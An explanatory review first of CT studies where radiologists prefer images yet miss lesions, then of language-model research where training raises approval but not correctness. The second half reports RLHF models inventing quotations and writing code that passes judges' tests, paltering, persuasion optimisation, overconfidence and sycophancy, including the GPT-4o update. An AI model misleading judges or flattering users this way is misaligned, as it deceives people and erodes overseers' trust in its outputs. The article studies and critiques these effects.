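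Radiologists can prefer images in which they miss more lesions, as *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* shows. Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) scanned 51 patients twice in one breath hold, once at 34.9 mGy with filtered back projection and once at 12.2 mGy with deep learning reconstruction. Three radiologists then rated the images and looked for lesions. They rated the low-dose images higher, but in those images they found only 47 of the 65 lesions measuring 5 mm or less, compared with 63 at the full dose. They also classified fewer lesions correctly as benign or malignant, 67.1% against 80.1%. They were less confident about the lesions in the low-dose images, so they may have partly sensed the problem. Because the dose and the reconstruction method changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

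Murphy's article for the radiology trade, *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%*, mentions the lower dose in its headline but not the missed lesions. It reports the researchers' warning about small lesions only further down.

In *First Results of a New Deep Learning Reconstruction Algorithm on Image Quality*, Greffier, Durand and colleagues (2023) relied on ratings alone. At a radiation dose of 6.3 mGy, a radiologist judged that metastases (tumours that had spread to the liver) were well visualised in 93% of cases with the algorithm's smoothest images, up from 37% with iterative reconstruction. The researchers did not count how many metastases readers found, and only one of the 30 patients was in the group with metastases under 1 cm. They nevertheless concluded that low-dose scans with this software could now be used to detect metastases.

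When the dose stays the same, readers sometimes rate images higher without any change in how well they detect disease. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) had three readers look for blood clots in the leg veins of 51 patients, then rate the images at least two weeks later. All three rated the deep learning images higher overall, but none found significantly more or fewer clots with them. Switching methods changed each reader's count of correctly identified patients by at most one. Only 20 patients had clots, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

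In *Deep learning-based combined noise reduction and contrast enhancement for post-neoadjuvant pancreatic cancer*, Hong, Jeon and colleagues (2025) gave three readers a harder task: judging from CT scans whether surgeons could completely remove a pancreatic tumour after chemotherapy. The researchers had surgical and laboratory results for all 114 patients. Software that reduced noise and boosted contrast more than doubled the contrast-to-noise ratio, from 5.7 to 12.6. The readers mostly rated the processed images higher, although all three thought they looked more artificial. Accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 65.8%, while calling every tumour removable would have been right 68.4% of the time. The AUCs were close to 0.5, the level of chance, with both kinds of image. Scarring from treatment can look like a tumour on CT, so the scans may not have contained the information readers needed. The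 software's maker funded the study, which makes its negative result more convincing.

Ratings and detection can also improve together. In *Improving detection performance of hepatocellular carcinoma and interobserver agreement* (Okimoto, Yasaka and colleagues, 2023), two readers looked for liver cancer in 26 patients who had it and 23 who didn't. They preferred the deep learning images to those from an older method, and a detection score similar to the AUC was also higher, at 0.925 compared with 0.878. Part of the gain came from one reader, whose false alarms fell from six to none, while the other reader had five with either method. The readers saw the deep learning images first, so any benefit from practice would have helped the older method.

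### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. Okimoto's team asked whether the software helps at a fixed dose, while Jensen and colleagues asked whether it can make up for a lower one. The label "low-dose" is also unreliable. *Low-dose liver CT* (Caruso, De Santis and colleagues, 2023) used an average dose of 24.1 mGy, well above the standard dose in the study of 44 patients. Its readers found 32 of 33 lesions of 5 mm or less with deep learning and 26 with iterative reconstruction.

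Slice thickness may matter too. A 5 mm lesion would span about four of the 1.25 mm slices that Caruso and colleagues used, but only two of the 2.5 mm slices that Njølstad and colleagues used. Caruso's team also tested detection at the software's medium setting, which readers preferred to the high setting even though the high setting removed more noise. Their preference may have been a useful sign that the high setting smoothed too much, but the team didn't test detection at that setting. About four fifths of the lesions in the study were benign, so it is weaker evidence about finding cancer.

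Studies also differ in how they check what readers find. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods in 121 patients at the same dose of 9.2 mGy. Both readers rated metastases as more visible with the high setting, but only the more experienced reader counted significantly more of them with it, 733 against 686. The team checked the difference only in patients for whom both readers' counts had changed in the same direction. They confirmed 14 extra metastases in ten patients, with a median size of 7 mm, and found one patient in whom deep learning had hidden a metastasis. Some small lesions become easier to find, but the team did not check most of the individual differences, and a reader who marks more spots may also raise more false alarms.

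Phantoms, which are artificial body parts with known lesions inside, tend to give more encouraging results. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2022), 20 readers saw pairs of images from an artificial liver and chose the one with lesions. At 10 mGy, deep learning raised the share of correct choices by 9.8 percentage points over iterative reconstruction, and the team estimated that it could cut the radiation dose by 42%. Largely the same team later found no such benefit in patients, using the same software and setting. The phantom had a uniform background, and readers only chose between two small crops. In a patient, radiologists must search a whole liver, where blood vessels, bile ducts and fatty patches can look like lesions. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* also found an improvement in phantoms, for 1 cm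 lesions, but notes that it did not test smaller lesions or real patients.

Even among patient studies, differences in dose do not fully explain differences in detection. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is it possible to use low-dose deep learning reconstruction*, divided 154 patients among three dose reductions. Detection of metastases with deep learning was not meaningfully worse after a cut of 30% or 50%. After a cut of 70%, it was 11 to 12 percentage points worse for metastases under 1 cm. Their 50% cut left a dose of 6.8 mGy, lower than the 7.8 mGy at which the 44-patient study lost about a quarter of all small lesions. The slight delay before the lower-dose scans in that study and differences in the lesions may each explain part of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, a hospital that wants to lower its dose should test detection on its own scanner, with lesions as small as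 the ones it needs to find.

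## Language models: approval that rises without correctness

Researchers can ask language models questions with known answers, then measure approval and correctness on the same outputs. In the first large projects, the two rose together. In later experiments, training under some conditions raised approval but barely changed correctness.

### When approval and accuracy rose together

Ouyang and colleagues called their preference-trained models InstructGPT. Besides beating a much larger GPT-3, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with a GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. TruthfulQA has its own answer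 key, so this gain does not depend on the contractors' approval.

The training made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, although mixing in ordinary next-word training greatly reduced this decline. The models also sometimes accepted false premises in questions.

The earlier summarisation models wrote longer summaries than people did, and judges could have preferred them for their length alone. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of their larger model's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size. After a correction for length, judges still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Judges also scored accuracy separately, based on how well the original post supported each summary, and the preference-trained models scored higher on that too.

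Those judges were well placed to notice errors. They could read the original Reddit post, and each summary was shorter than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Most tasks that people now give to language models are harder to check.

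Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three: human feedback, programmed checks of answers (mostly in mathematics and coding), and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that developers use rubrics and programmed checks in large-scale training. Preference probably matters most for open-ended requests, which no program can mark right or wrong.

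### An experiment in which only approval rose

Wen and colleagues measured approval and correctness before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

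The models had 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first learned to imitate human-written answers, then trained by reinforcement learning on one of three rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model fitted to votes from Arena.
- **Programming:** a point for passing the two simplest tests.

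The team then hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. These judges assessed outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether a model had been trained with RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and they could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task and up to $9 in the programming task. An output counted as approved if the judge thought it more likely right than wrong.

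Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The table gives the other results before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

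The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase does not come from a different mix of questions.

The rise in approval understates how much worse the judging became. Let w be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and r the share that are right but rejected. Then

error rate = w + r

approval gap = w − r.

If correctness stays the same, the approval gap rises by as much as approval does. With the task-specific reward, w + r rose by 15.6 points and w − r by 6.0, so w rose by 10.8 points and r by 4.8. Judges approved more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, which partly offset the rise in approval. A team that tracks only the approval gap can therefore miss a large fall in its judges' accuracy. In the programming task, r hardly changed, so nearly all the extra mistakes were approvals of faulty programs.

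Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes when judging the model's outputs after RLHF, so the results are not explained by a few gullible judges. The judges also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes to judge answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF).

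### Invented evidence and programs that pass simple tests

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Judges often found the original model's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, but the RLHF model's were more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the RLHF model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, it quoted real sentences selectively. It also argued more consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error.

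Faulty programs from the RLHF model could pass all three to five tests that a judge had written, even though those tests were not used in training. Faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test. In one example, the judge caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the error in the RLHF model's program, which passed 26.8%.

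The RLHF model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. This made them harder to read, so judges relied more on their tests. The programs contained fewer lines that crash on unusual inputs, which judges often looked for first.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the faulty programs from the RLHF model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

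### Training on correctness instead

In a control experiment, the team replaced the imperfect rewards with the true objective, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Judges assessed 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong outputs more convincing.

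The control also shows a drawback of rewarding correctness alone. The reading model earned nothing for a good explanation, so its explanations were generally unconvincing. Judges often said they were unsure, and a correct answer is less useful when the reader can't tell whether to believe it. In the programming task, by contrast, the judges' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked.

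### How far the result extends

A reward based on two tests imitated hurried reviewers fairly well. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one judge's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). However, a developer that already has 34 tests per problem would probably train on all of them.

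The time limits matter more. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,800 words and takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so judges with three minutes could only search it. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More time would probably have helped, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare judges of different ability. They note that people who vote on public leaderboards may spend only a minute.

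The most serious criticism is that, during training, the models usually lacked the information needed to answer the questions. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment. They found that the training program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as not containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Training could therefore improve little besides the plausibility of the argument. In the rerun, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

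Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full passage.

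Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real reviewers with little time can't check a long document. Judges in the earlier research they drew on hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper didn't mention the restriction. The critics have the better case that this wasn't a standard training setup, since a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let the model read them.

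The rerun did not involve human judges, so it does not show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more persuasive. Suppose that judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approve, rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment with the same kind of reward. Each wrong answer would then be harder to spot, but the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall slightly, from 0.51 × 46.7% = 24% to 0.28 × 70.2% = 20%.

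The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, and the two tests did measure part of what makes a program correct. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so they can't say how much of the effect would remain. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

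### When the judge cannot see the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies statements made without regard for whether they are true, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit. In 3,600 simulated shopping scenarios, a user wanted a particular feature but could see only prices before buying. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it didn't, or not told either way. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

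| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

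index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and the model's claim|,

which is 0 if the claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Much of the useful information was still in the model, but its statements to users depended less on it.

Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. A paltering answer lowered the value users got from their decisions by 0.49 on the study's scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. Paltering became the most harmful form of misleading answer, and checking each sentence for accuracy would miss it.

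The shopping test is an extreme case, because the reward came before anyone could find out whether the product suited them. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF raised the frequency of empty rhetoric, vague wording, paltering and unsupported claims by only 8 to 10 points each. An AI judge assigned those labels, and people who labelled the responses agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The evidence outside the shopping test is therefore weaker, and like Wen and colleagues' results, it comes from small models.

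Developers can also optimise models directly for persuasion. In experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a reward model compared at least 12 candidate replies at each turn of a conversation and chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This best-of-n selection could make models substantially more persuasive. Such a reward favours a true reply only if its truth helps persuade the listener.

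### Confidence after training

A model can limit the harm from its mistakes by indicating which answers are doubtful. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_bins (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

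Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Preference training can damage calibration even if the judges are reliable. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these figures are accurate. If judges prefer the first answer at the same odds, 1.5 to 1, the formula for an ideally trained model multiplies that answer's odds by 1.5 to the power k. At k = 5, its probability rises to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

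Biased reward models make this worse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models score confident answers higher regardless of their quality, much as crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive text. Correcting the reward for this bias lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, tuning raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 6 to 19 points. Adding the chat format raised ECE to 22 points. In that format, ECE was 11 points for the larger Llama model and 42 for the smaller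 Gemma model. Instruction tuning usually combines imitation of written answers with RLHF, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase in ECE came from preference training.

Depending on how the researchers asked, the models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

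Rewards for correct answers can cause overconfidence too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training on checkable mathematics problems made overconfident models even more overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an explanation from earlier research that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Replacing human approval with an answer key stops models from being rewarded for wrong answers that judges miss, but it leaves this incentive to guess.

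How closely the newest models' confidence matches their accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that models tested in June 2026 were overconfident by up to 29 points. Of the leading models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models had better calibration scores than the human tester, though newer models were not always better than older ones. But in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's confidence in detecting hallucinations exceeded its accuracy by 16 points, and GPT-6 Luna's by 18.

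Confident mistakes also remain common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers for which models from six developers had given a numerical confidence. Under the original scoring, 72% of these answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional rescoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, lowered that share to about 50%.

None of these studies of the newest models compares the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show what caused the overconfidence. They do suggest that a model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident,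 but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. A reviewer with limited time could check the least confident answers first, as long as they also check some of the confident ones.

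## Agreeable and warm answers

People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them or sounds kind, rather than because they missed an error. Such an answer can mislead them about a fact, or about how they behaved in a quarrel, where there is no answer key.

### Agreement in early chat models

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-cited study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by keeping a question the same and changing what the user said about it. Feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution became more positive when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. Suggesting a wrong answer, even with "I'm really not sure" attached, lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When the user replied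 to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer, since the user may have spotted an error. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one, which it calls regressive sycophancy.

All five models were trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in people's preference judgements. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

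The team then compared replies that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with replies that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the endorsement, which was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction explained nothing. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show that a false argument had persuaded them, not that they enjoyed agreement.

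Best-of-n selection with this reward model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, but reinforcement learning against it made biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes more common. The language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

### How much votes reward agreement

Researchers at Meta have since examined three sets of human votes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claims. The model's labels for whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority label of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both replies were equally agreeable.

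| Votes | More agreeable reply won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable reply won | More agreeable reply's share of wins when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak because the gaps between wins and losses are only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps are small partly because many pairs were tied. When the replies differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in two of the datasets, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Training can turn such odds into a large change in behaviour.

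However, the more agreeable reply may have won because it was right. People's preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was correct, with a gap of about 14 points for correct factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Arena. These figures are also not adjusted for reply quality or model strength. For Prolific, the adjusted odds in favour of a more sycophantic answer were only 1.12 to 1.

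The datasets disagree about the most troubling cases, in which the user was wrong. When users made unsound moral claims or misjudged a dispute with someone, the more agreeable reply was favoured by 23.4 points on Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so they may be defending their own opinions. Community Alignment's researchers recruited people in several countries to study differences in values. The datasets differ in too many ways to show which of these matters, but a team could probably reduce the reward for sycophancy by changing who votes and what it asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this incentive but did not train a model on any of the votes to test its effect.

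Replacing human judges with an AI judge does not remove the problem. The same team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, using a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on an opposite set that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites, and the rate was higher for all 20 values. However, the team had picked values that were likely to show the effect, and for 20 values picked at random, the difference went both ways.

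### What agreement does to the person

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with people because it is hard to establish whether an answer about a family quarrel is right. They sent 11 models three kinds of message and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or was planning.

On open requests for advice, the models endorsed the user at a rate 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the poster 51% of the time, although the community had decided that each of these posters had behaved badly. On descriptions of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the user 47% of the time.

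Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 is best read as a difference in percentage points, because it is the average of 48, 51 and 47. On requests for advice, a rate 49% higher than the human rate of 39% would be only 58%, but the models' rate was about 87%. The rates for advice and for harmful acts also leave out replies that did not explicitly take a side. The median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so outright endorsement was less common than "87%" suggests.

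The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them. The table compares the people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

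| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or to AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The 10% drop in the live chats is half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had seen sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

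Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again, and some described it as objective or fair. A developer who trained a model on those quality ratings would reward the replies that made people less likely to apologise. Telling participants that the reply came from AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

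The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found people often took them as approval. In the live chats, the model had only the participant's account, and some participants may have had little to apologise for. The study measured what people intended after a single conversation, not what they later did.

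### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

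Before the launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were mostly concerned about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the new version.

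The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

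The update did well on both the training reward and users' approval. Only the testers, who were judging something closer to what the company wanted, gave any warning. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results are good.

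The company also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help when users get tired of flattery, but it may not help much with personal advice, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more eager to return to the model that had taken their side.

### The accuracy cost of a warm style

In people, a friendly tone and agreement often go together, because people soften hard truths to protect a relationship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They took 1,617 conversations that users had shared with researchers and the public, and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. Then they trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies.

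The original and the warm models answered the same questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned a feeling or a mistaken belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
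| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, without showing how the researchers arrived at it. That range is above the typical result, since the average increases in errors on the four sets of questions ran from 4.9 to 8.6 points. It seems to describe particular models under the worst conditions. In the paper's charts, Qwen-32b lost well over ten points in some conditions, while GPT-4o lost about six points or less. For a plain question, 7.4 points is the better estimate of the increase in errors.

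Training for warmth hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Only the smallest model did noticeably worse, scoring 8.6 points lower on one test. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in error rate only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that training on these conversations was not harmful in itself.

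The researchers trained the models to imitate replies in a style they had chosen, without using votes on which replies people preferred. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy models can lose when they are trained to be warm, but it doesn't show that preference training makes them warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this.

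The cold-style control is also imperfect, because direct, concise replies may improve accuracy by themselves. A better comparison would use the same conversations without any rewriting. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three models of about 8 billion parameters and a larger collection of 15,870 conversations. They also trained the models on 4,803 warm replies to questions resembling those in the tests. The table averages their results over the three models. All figures are in percentage points except those in the last row, where the original models averaged 3.7.

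| Change after training on | Unrewritten replies | Warm replies | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common misconceptions | −7 | −6 | −1 |
| Accuracy on trivia | −7 | −7 | −1 |
| Accuracy on medical questions | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3 | +5 | −15 |
| Empathy score on counselling questions | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.05 |

Training on unrewritten replies reduced accuracy as much as training on warm ones, so for these small models the losses seem to come mainly from the mismatch between casual conversations and factual questions. Warmth training on test-like questions preserved accuracy but made all three models less honest under pressure, in that what they said more often contradicted the beliefs they reported when not pressed. It also did not raise the average empathy score on counselling questions, although the warm version scored highest in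 17 of 18 comparisons on Shi and colleagues' own measures of empathy.

The two teams' results are compatible if small models are more easily damaged by any retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their control on larger models, and the warm versions did worse than cold versions trained on the same conversations. Training those larger models on the original replies would show how much of the difference comes from warmth and how much from the benefits of a concise style.

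Shi and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment closer to preference training, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model mainly for empathy. Its empathy scores rose, but its factual recall and honesty fell.

### Where models stand in late 2026

Recent models differ widely in how readily they agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages that each contained a claim the user wanted the model to accept. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% for the best model to 48% for the worst. On average, the models gave in to 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it.

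Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points, when a one-paragraph description of the user came just before the message. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A description of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user contributed to sycophancy. These increases occur while the model is in use, so a developer who tests it only without information about the user will miss them.

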